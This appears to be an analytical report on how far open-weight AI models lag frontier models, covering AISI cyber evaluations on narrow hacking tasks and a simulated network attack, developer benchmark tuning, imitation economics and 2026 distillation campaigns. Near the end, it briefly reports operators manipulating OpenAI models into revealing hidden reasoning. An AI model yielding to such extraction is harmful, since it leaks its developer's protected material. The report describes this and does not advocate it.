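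The July figure combines two kinds of test. One consists of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. AISI rates 18 of them as suitable for technical people without security training, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model from five months earlier.

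The other test is a simulated company network of about 20 computers called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was released.

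AISI is cautious about concluding that followers pick up isolated skills sooner than the ability to carry out a long attack, although its results point that way. It has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, and it cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The networks also have no active defenders. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

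CAISI's cyber tests agree with AISI's narrow tasks. They place GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, a lag of just over four months. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a longer lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on a version of the ECI that covers only cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the longer lag doesn't mean that followers fell further behind on cyber over the summer. Epoch AI's own figures, four months in May and six to seven in October, don't show a trend either, because the May figure is for general capability.

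### Why one model can have several lags

DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 each went through several evaluations, so their results show how much depends on the choice of test.

| Basis of comparison | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Results published by the developer | about 2 months | 2 months or less |
| 70 narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | 5 months | 4 months |
| 32-step network attack (AISI) | at least 7 months | almost 7 months |
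| All domains (CAISI and CAISI) | 8 months | 6 months |

The developers' own results give by far the shortest lags. The lag for GLM-5.2 is based on Z.ai's statement that the model's coding ability lay between that of Claude Opus 4.7, which was two months old, and that of the newer Opus 4.8. Developers choose tests on which their models do well. They may also train on problems that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises the score more than it raises the model's ability on other work. CAISI guards against the first problem by committing to its benchmarks before it sees any results, and against the second by including tests that outsiders cannot see.

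PortBench is one of these private tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test of software repair, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, they scored 42% and 60%, and GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro, which was two months older. Tuning to public benchmarks would explain GLM-5.2's weaker results on PortBench, though PortBench may also require skills that the public test does not. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so its estimates of the lag may be too short.

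Even without any tuning, the mix of tasks affects the measured lag. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking, gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. By scaling01's calculation, Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months behind on that index and about 5 months behind on the ECI. Moonshot had published the model's results on 35 benchmarks, 24 of which tested vision or work as an agent. None of the 35 covered cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, so they were of little use for assessing dangerous capabilities.

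The lag may also be shorter when models are given the same budget than when they are given the same amount of computation. AISI gave every model the same limit on the text it could process in a run. At list prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker with $85 could run V4 Pro about 70 times. The extra attempts would help much more if V4 Pro fails by chance than if it always gets stuck at the same step.

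### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Nearly all these estimates measure the lag from the date a company releases a model, although its staff may already have been using the model for months. Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the true lag because it can score only models with enough public test results.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how much the measured lag can depend on the starting date. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access from 24 February 2026 and selected partners from 7 April. The public got Fable 5, which had nearly the same estimated ECI score, on 9 June. A follower that reached that score on 9 October would be 4 months behind the public release, 6 months behind the limited release and 7.5 months behind the first known use inside the company. The 7.5-month figure is the best measure of how far behind the follower's researchers are. For defenders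 who had to wait for the June release, the 4-month figure is a better measure of how long they had the capability before the follower matched it.

If companies always held models back for the same length of time, every measured lag would be too short by the same amount and the trend would be unaffected. If the delay grew, followers would appear to catch up when they had not. In July 2026 scaling01 suspected that this was happening, and that Kimi K3 looked so close mainly because American companies were keeping their best models to themselves. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, replies that such delays are not new. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release in 2023. If Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, the equivalent delay before Fable 5's release was 114 days. Two cases are too few to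 settle the matter, but they don't support the idea that delays have steadily lengthened.

Followers may hold models back as well. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November, so its lag is about a month longer if measured to the release of the weights rather than the release of the product.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

A chart based on the Artificial Analysis index, which circulated widely in mid-2026, showed the open-weight lag falling steadily from the summer of 2024. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended the line to zero to get the tongue-in-cheek prediction in the title. Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. The coding lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lags on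 most other tests had grown moderately.

The LessWrong post *how far do open weights trail the frontier* redrew the chart with ECI scores and found no such collapse. The index's emphasis on coding is a likelier cause of the collapse in the original chart than the possibility the post raises, that the original ignored the index's upper limit of 100. Stretching the scale near that limit would not change the models' ranking, so it would not change the dates an analyst matches. When 3 December 2026 arrived, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

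Cloutier and colleagues instead see a cycle. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each of which began when a leading company pulled ahead with a new kind of ability. Followers then worked out how the company had done it and closed the gap. In the era of early chatbots, open-weight models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. In the era of reasoning models, they needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September 2024. In the era of agents, which the analysts date from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Kimi K2.6 caught up in 4.8 months. The analysts conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

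The cycle fits other evidence, including Epoch AI's finding that the gap closed completely for a time in 2024, just before reasoning models appeared. The halving is less certain, because it rests on only three eras and the analysts chose the starting models and benchmarks partly by taste. Open-weight models took six months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the analysts' tests. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the catch-up time fell by less than a third from the previous era. Measuring the time to match an era's first model also leaves out what the leaders released in the meantime. When DeepSeek caught up with o1-preview in May 2025, OpenAI and Google had already moved ahead with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

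If the lag moves in cycles, the average lag is a poor guide to the lead behind any particular restriction. A company that withholds the first model of a new kind starts with a larger lead than average, while one that withholds a late refinement may have almost no lead.

AISI's series is the best evidence of a shorter lag for a dangerous capability, because the same organisation compared models on the same 70 tasks. The fall from 6–10 months to 4–7 months is probably real, although the ranges overlap and the later one is based on two models. The lag doesn't appear to have shortened further, since AISI judged in a follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the gap had broadly held since July. This is notable because AISI had warned in July that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jumps that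 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring.

The frontier accelerated over the same period. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on the ECI in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That is roughly twice the earlier pace of 14 points a year, though Epoch AI revises its scores as new results come in. The equation for catch-up in proportion to the gap predicts a steady lag, with a temporary dip after the frontier accelerates, so the lags from late 2026 may be slightly shorter than the steady lag.

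The series therefore supports the conclusion that the lag is shrinking in coding, and that it fell once in cyber skills, between 2025 and mid-2026. For general capability, it shows no reliable trend in either direction. A straight-line projection of the lag to zero has already failed once, and the increase in Epoch AI's estimate from three months to four is too small to show that followers are falling further behind.

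## What followers learn from proof of success and published methods

A follower that catches up within months rarely starts from nothing. Rivals learn from an announcement that a capability is possible, which affects whether they try to build it. If the method is published, they also learn how to build it, which affects how many attempts they need. A company that withholds a model and keeps its methods secret may still give rivals proof of success by revealing that the model exists.

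### How proof of success changes a rival's decision

Suppose a project costs a company 30 and returns 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the company thinks it has a 20% chance of success, the expected return is 20, which is 10 less than the cost, so it rejects the project. At an 80% chance, the expected return is 80 and the expected profit is 50, so it goes ahead. The break-even point is a 30% chance.

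A rival's success can cause such a jump because the 20% combines two doubts. The company may see a 25% chance that present techniques can produce the capability at all and, if so, an 80% chance that its own team would succeed, which multiply to 20%. Once a rival has succeeded, only the doubt about the team remains, and the estimate rises to 80%. For a weaker team that gives itself a 25% chance, the estimate rises from about 6% to 25%, which is still below the break-even point. Proof of success therefore draws in strong developers much more than weak ones.

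Knowing that a rival has succeeded also affects how long a team persists. Suppose there are five equally promising approaches, and exactly one works if the capability is possible. A team that starts out 25% confident that it is possible, and then sees four approaches fail, should give the last one only a 6% chance of working. A team that sees the same four failures but knows a rival has succeeded should be certain that the last one will work. The first team will probably give up without trying it.

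News of a success can also attract more competitors, which shortens the expected wait for the next success even if no team gets better at the work.

One company's success can persuade others to attempt the same thing. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that many people thought impossible until Roger Bannister set it in 1954. The effect is stronger when the success is more surprising. A company that already thought it had a 70% chance of succeeding would have gone ahead without the proof.

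### How published methods save experiments

Suppose a team knows that one of five approaches works, and needs two months to test each. If it tests them one at a time, it needs three attempts on average, or six months. If a rival's description rules out three approaches, the average falls to one and a half attempts, or three months. A complete published method reduces the number of attempts to one, which still takes two months because the team has to do the work itself.

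Rivals can get some of this information from a product even if its maker publishes nothing about it. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), for example, Ho infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they are probably several times smaller than the models they derive from.

### The attempts to match GPT-3

OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion adjustable weights, in May 2020, but kept the weights and its training software to itself. Ben Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models in 2022 for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, and the first successful deliberate copy, Meta's OPT-175B, came after 23 months. Cottier counted a model as a copy only if it had the same architecture and scored within 2% of the original.

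The seven months are more relevant to lead time than the 23, because a rival that wants the capability doesn't need an exact copy. But DeepMind's researchers had begun building larger language models before GPT-3 appeared, so they were not simply reacting to it. Google took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3, although it had the necessary engineers, data and chips. Cottier concludes that these leading laboratories lacked an appreciation of how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size.

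Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that sped up followers most, ahead of donated compute and free software. Most of the excitement came after the paper, when outside users began to show what they could do with the model through OpenAI's online service. Cottier's best guess is that knowledge of GPT-3 brought forward the work at DeepMind and Google by six months. If so, Gopher would have arrived 13 months after GPT-3 without that knowledge, instead of seven. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months, and Cottier could not separate the effects of the paper, the publicity and private knowledge.

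Cottier's cost estimates help to show what published methods saved.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta spent about an eighth as much on compute as OpenAI, but much of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. Published methods seem to have saved Meta only a modest amount on experiments. OpenAI's total spending was 4.1 times the cost of its final run and Meta's was 3.5 times, and the difference should have been much larger if the methods had greatly reduced the number of experiments. However, the estimate of OpenAI's total could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Published methods and tools may have saved more in staff, since Meta needed fewer than half as many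 people.

Some of the help came from companies other than OpenAI. Meta's team used software for training very large models that researchers at the chip company NVIDIA had published. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which the release of tools, datasets and smaller models makes it easier to reproduce a model that its developer keeps closed. Others can therefore publish substitutes even if the developer keeps every detail secret.

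Compute was the main obstacle for followers, followed by expertise. Academic groups, very small companies and state laboratories had the same paper and proof of success as DeepMind, but Cottier was 85% confident that none of them had publicly produced a comparable model on its own in the two years after GPT-3.

### AlphaFold 2 without a published method

The reproduction of AlphaFold 2 is a better test of how far a team can get without a published method. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. DeepMind, which developed it, presented it around the start of December 2020 at CASP14, a contest in which programs predict structures that their developers have not seen. It did far better than any other entry. DeepMind described five broad ideas behind the program but withheld the exact architecture and training details.

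A group led from the University of Washington set out to build something similar. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) describes how the group tried different combinations of the five ideas. DeepMind had said that its network passed information back and forth between two parts, one for the protein's sequence and one for the distances between the protein's building blocks. The group tested many ways of arranging this exchange and produced a network considerably better than its own earlier program, which had come second to AlphaFold 2 at CASP14. Adding a third part for the positions of atoms in space improved the results again.

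The new program, RoseTTAFold, entered a continuous public test on 15 May 2021, less than six months after the conference. Over the next five weeks, it beat every other program in that test on 69 medium and hard proteins. The group's paper came out on 15 July, the same day as DeepMind's full description of AlphaFold 2.

RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy but did not match it. Reading the values from a chart, Ho puts RoseTTAFold's average accuracy score on the CASP14 proteins at about 80% and AlphaFold 2's at about 90%, and estimates that RoseTTAFold took roughly half as much compute to train. Baek and colleagues suggest that their chips' limited memory, or design choices that differed from DeepMind's, may have held them back. DeepMind reported using several chips for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold needed minutes on one chip after searching for related proteins.

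A strong group with an outline of the method closed most of the gap with DeepMind in about half a year. The case cannot show how long the group would have taken with only DeepMind's scores, or how a less experienced group would have done with the same outline.

### OpenAI's o1 and the reasoning models that followed

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first major reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later, in January 2025. On the combined benchmark score that Cloutier and colleagues use, R1 was 12 points behind the leader, whereas the gap at the start of the previous era was 36 points. An updated R1 closed the gap in May, so DeepSeek took about twice as long to match the leader as it took to release its first similar model.

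Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Several other developers released reasoning models within months.

The four months probably overstate how quickly rivals learned from the announcement. Cloutier and colleagues point out that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was already publishing research on letting models compute for longer before they answer. OpenAI also probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Ho reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of the announcement. If the rumour is true, a well-equipped rival worked out the idea very quickly, and the remaining months went into scaling it up and making a product. Developers may also have trained on one another's outputs, which makes it harder to tell what they gained from the idea alone.

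### What imitation costs in other industries

Economists have measured imitation in older industries, where samples are larger. Edwin Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* summarises a 1981 study of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. On average, imitating a product cost 65% as much as developing the original and took 70% as long. The costs included factories and marketing as well as research. The figures came from real imitations for 34 products and from the original developers' estimates for the other 14.

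Imitation costs varied widely around the averages. For about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original. For one product in seven, it cost at least as much, often because the original developer had know-how from related products that was not in any patent. For two unpatented products, firms said that a patent would have made imitation cheaper and faster by forcing them to disclose information they had kept secret.

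Mansfield measured an imitator's time from the start of its research, so the 70% leaves out any time before the imitator decided to try. Proof of success shortens that period. The ratio can also help interpret lags in AI. If a follower starts only when the leader announces a success, and needs 70% as long as the leader did, a six-month lag implies that the leader's project took less than nine months. If the project took longer, the follower must have started before the announcement or worked unusually fast.

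Using data from 100 American firms, Mansfield found in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) that rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, on average. They generally knew how the finished product or process worked within about a year.

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed 650 research managers in 130 lines of business. In most lines, managers typically said that duplicating a major innovation took one to three years and that only three to five firms could do it. They rated their own firm's independent research as the most effective way to learn about a rival's technology, at 4.8 out of 7 for processes and 5.0 for products. Publications and technical meetings scored 4.1 for both. One manager explained that trying to work out what a competitor had done could also help with the firm's other research.

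These industries moved more slowly than AI, and many of their products needed new factories, so the surveys are a poor guide to how many months a restriction might gain. They do show that imitators usually had to do substantial work of their own.

### Whether copying can make up for less compute

Ho doubts that copying allows a developer with far less compute to compete at the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Copied ideas could make up for this only if they helped the poorer developers much more than Anthropic. But rich companies also read academic papers, study open-weight models and hire researchers from poorer organisations. An improvement that benefits everyone equally leaves a tenfold difference in compute unchanged.

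Ho also argues that copying takes time. Even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would have to train a new model, which might take three months, while the rival kept advancing. Most followers would first have to find out which ideas worked. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which Ho takes as evidence that they cannot skip this work just by copying.

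Ho cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. This seems far too small to offset a tenfold disadvantage, but, as Ho acknowledges, market value and a model's ability are not directly comparable.

The argument that knowledge flows both ways is about who leads at the frontier. Shared knowledge, like cheaper training, can help a follower reach a fixed capability sooner even if the leader benefits just as much. But the time needed for a training run sets a minimum lag in reaching that capability for any follower that has yet to start one.

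The spending on experiments is harder to interpret because the total does not separate original research from the work of copying. Levin and colleagues found that firms learn about rivals mainly through their own research, so a developer that copies a great deal may still run many experiments, because it has to find out which of the leader's choices matter and adapt them to its own data and chips. Ho's figures do show that access to other developers' ideas has not removed the need for compute.

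Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimate how much methods contribute compared with compute. They analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their equation has the form

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + b log(compute) + shared progress + developer's advantage + remainder

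where y is the share of questions a model answers correctly and b measures the benefit of extra compute. Shared progress covers improvements that reach the whole field, and the developer's advantage covers whatever makes one company's models consistently better for the same compute. The remainder is specific to each model. Tenfold more compute raises the left-hand side by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69%.

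Shared progress over the period had the same effect as 7.5 times more compute. But the compute used for the best model grew about 5,000-fold, and compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. This supports Ho's view that copied methods alone won't let a follower catch up with the leader.

The results are different for a fixed score. The compute major developers needed to score 15%, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold. Shared progress and the developers' own advantages contributed about equally to the fall. Secrecy about methods may therefore do more to slow followers trying to reach a fixed capability than to keep a leader ahead at the frontier. However, 15% is a low score on a single test, and a dangerous capability may depend on different methods. A developer's advantage may also come from better data or engineers, which a rival could not copy from a paper. Two models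 from one company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency, so knowing a company's general approach would not guarantee that a rival could match its best results.

### What secrecy can delay

Suppose a follower needs two months to work out a method and three months to train a model. Publishing the method saves the follower at most two months. If secrecy doubles the time needed to work out the method, the follower finishes two months later. Training takes three months in either case.

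Managers surveyed by Levin and colleagues rated secrecy as better protection for processes (4.3 out of 7) than for products (3.6). A firm can hide a process inside its factory, but it wants customers to see what its product can do. Similarly, an AI company can keep its training method private, but anyone who pays can test its model. The managers thought lead time, or being first, gave more protection than secrecy, rating it 5.1 for processes and 5.4 for products.

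If details of AI methods took a year to leak, as in Mansfield's survey, most followers would catch up before the leak. The measured lags of roughly four to eight months suggest either that information leaks faster in AI or that followers work much of it out for themselves, as RoseTTAFold's developers did. Preventing leaks would do little to slow a group like theirs once it had heard the five broad ideas DeepMind presented. DeepMind could have presented only its scores, but other groups would still have learned from them that such accuracy was possible.

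A developer has to keep quiet about a result to withhold proof of success. Cottier estimates that OpenAI delayed its GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed its Gopher paper by nine, both partly to put off wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thinks both delays significantly slowed other developers but does not estimate by how much. Keeping quiet should gain the most time when the result would surprise rivals. Cottier thinks GPT-3 came about 11 months earlier than the field would have expected, so news of it gave rivals more reason to change their plans than a routine improvement would have.

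Keeping a new model secret makes it harder for a company to attract the customers and investors it needs. A company can compromise by announcing a model but withholding access to it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. This stops outsiders from using the model, but rivals still learn that the capability is possible and, from any published test results, roughly how strong it is.

Silence can also leave defenders unprepared. Suppose that in January a developer has a model that can write exploits, and that a follower would need five months to build one. If the developer announces the model immediately and this prompts the follower to start, the follower finishes in June and defenders have five months to prepare. If the developer waits until April, the follower finishes in September and defenders still have five months. They gain time only if the developer warns them privately. Software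 makers who are told in January and keep it secret have eight months. But if the follower had already started in January without the announcement, it finishes in June anyway, and defenders who first hear of the danger in April have only two months.

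## Training on a rival's outputs

When a company lets customers use a model, its rivals learn that the model's abilities are possible. They can also send the model questions, collect the answers and train their own models on them, which developers call distillation. The model that supplies the answers is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student.

### From prompts to a trained student

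The developer first writes many prompts for the skill it wants, such as repairing software. It sends them to the teacher, usually through the online service that other customers use, and saves the replies. It then discards the bad ones. A computer can check mathematical answers against known solutions and run programs to see whether they work, and another model can grade replies that have no single right answer. The student trains on the remaining replies and becomes more likely to answer each prompt as the teacher did.

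In a small project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The project appears in a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers short of compute because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

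A teacher's replies are more useful for training when they include its reasoning. In OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security work, student models did better when trained on the teacher's exact reasoning than on summaries of it, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI therefore tries to hide the full reasoning from customers.

After copying the teacher, the student usually goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and learns from its own successes. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how DeepSeek did this. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and a program gives each attempt a reward. Training then depends on how each attempt compares with the others:

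advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Distillation can help a weak student model avoid this, because a student that has learned to copy worked solutions will sometimes succeed.

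A strong model may not need a rival's outputs to improve. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it worked solutions first. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Answers and probabilities

In the strict sense, distillation means training one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It might give "therefore" 60%, "so" 30% and everything else 10%. A student trained on these probabilities gets more information from each token than one trained only on the finished text, because it also learns that "so" was a reasonable choice where the teacher wrote "therefore".

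A developer can do this with its own models, and anyone can do it with an open-weight model. A rival that receives only text from a closed model can train only on that text. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that calling this distillation is inaccurate, but nearly all the disputes of 2026 are about this kind of training.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The best public evidence of how much a student model can learn comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into smaller models and published the results. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek used about 600,000 examples of reasoning and 200,000 of other tasks, such as writing, to train Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly its weights).

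Ho appears to be mistaken in describing this as distillation in the strict sense. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) also describes ordinary training on a set of examples. The experiment is therefore a fair guide to what a rival could do with text alone, provided the rival could also get the teacher's full reasoning.

The table gives the scores for R1 and its Qwen students on AIME, on a broader set of mathematics problems called MATH, and on the GPQA-Diamond science questions.

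| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 is much larger than it appears in the second column, with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only some for each token. The 32-billion-parameter student is about a twentieth of that size and came within 10 percentage points of R1 on all three tests. The smallest student still solved most of the MATH problems but retained little of R1's ability on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among four options gives 25%.

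DeepSeek also ran large-scale reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model without a teacher, but the distilled version did better. So for a small model, copying a strong teacher can work better than repeating the process that made the teacher strong. But somebody had to train the teacher first, and every student began as a model that Alibaba or Meta had already trained on a huge amount of text.

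### How much compute distillation saves

The DeepSeek examples averaged about 5,000 tokens each, so Ho estimates the whole set at roughly 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its own base model on 14.8 trillion, about 3,700 times as many. Distillation takes far less data than training a base model, but a developer still needs a base model to start from.

Ho guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad, near-frontier ability several-fold, but probably not ten-fold, which is roughly the advantage frontier companies have over their poorer rivals. The reduction can be far larger for a narrow skill. Matching the distilled models' MATH scores without distillation would have taken orders of magnitude more pretraining compute, while matching their GPQA-Diamond scores would have taken only several times more.

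Two other cases suggest a similar saving across many skills. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used other improvements as well as distillation, so Ho treats six-fold as an upper limit on distillation's saving. GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet human judges preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. The saving is in data for Olmo 3 and in model size for GPT-5-mini, and neither converts neatly into a saving in compute.

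Ho gives several reasons for caution. Small models cannot store all the information that a large one can, and Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Distilled models may also be better at popular benchmarks than at other work. Leading companies can withhold their strongest models from the public, and the student still needs its own reinforcement learning.

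The falling-cost formula gives a rough estimate of how much time such a saving gains. A k-fold saving shortens the lag by ln(k)/ln(g) years, where g is the yearly fall in cost. If distillation cuts the cost four-fold, a follower with a fixed budget gains 15 months at g = 3 and 6.5 months at g = 13. If its budget grows 3.5-fold a year, the gains are 7.1 and 4.4 months, respectively. These gains are about as long as the measured lags, or longer, but they probably overstate the effect, because the formula assumes that the cost of compute is the follower's only obstacle, and because part of the yearly fall in cost may itself come from distillation.

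### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the developers bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

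The last column of the table assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Ho takes from Nathan Lambert, who leads post-training at the Allen Institute for AI.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged | Main targets | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | coding, use of tools and computers, vision | 34 billion |
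| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding as an agent, use of tools | 130 billion |

The volume alleged against MiniMax is over 30 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. The volume alleged against DeepSeek is less than half the R1 figure, and DeepSeek apparently used some of the alleged volume to have Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, which takes few tokens relative to what the student model learns. These volumes don't measure how many replies were kept after filtering or how much the student models improved.

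Anthropic attributed the campaigns through internet addresses, account details that matched the developers' staff, and reports from other companies. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours. A follower can therefore start collecting data from a new model almost as soon as it is available.

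In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly China-based groups of copying American models through accounts that hid their identity, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kratsios also acknowledged that the copies lacked the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). In July, American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment, as AsiaOne reports.

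In a joint advisory in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the original three companies, and called distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy. Some details are hard to reconcile with release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out seven months after R1, so it could have contributed only to later versions.

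The agencies also attribute part of Moonshot's Kimi K3 to "significant" data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was available for only part of June, and outside analysts were already evaluating K3 in July. If they are right about the data, Moonshot added it late in training, within weeks of getting access.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson said that companies everywhere use distillation, that some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that China would retaliate if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. In DeepSeek's earlier account of its training, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers from OpenAI models. They state that they did not intentionally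 add such material in the last phase of the base model's training, which leaves open what DeepSeek used in later stages.

### Countermeasures and substitutes

A company cannot block all the prompts used for distillation, because each one may look like an ordinary request. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns, such as thousands of variations on one prompt arriving from coordinated accounts. It also tightened identity checks for the types of account resellers exploited most, and began sharing evidence with other companies. The US security agencies recommend going further by subtly altering replies to suspected distillers to make the data less useful.

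These early measures did not stop the practice. In September, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, almost seven times the February figure (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). OpenAI found another campaign, which began in early July. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated its models into revealing their hidden reasoning without breaking its encryption. OpenAI logged 16,000 such requests from 4,000 accounts (Downing, 2026, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*). It attributed part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*).

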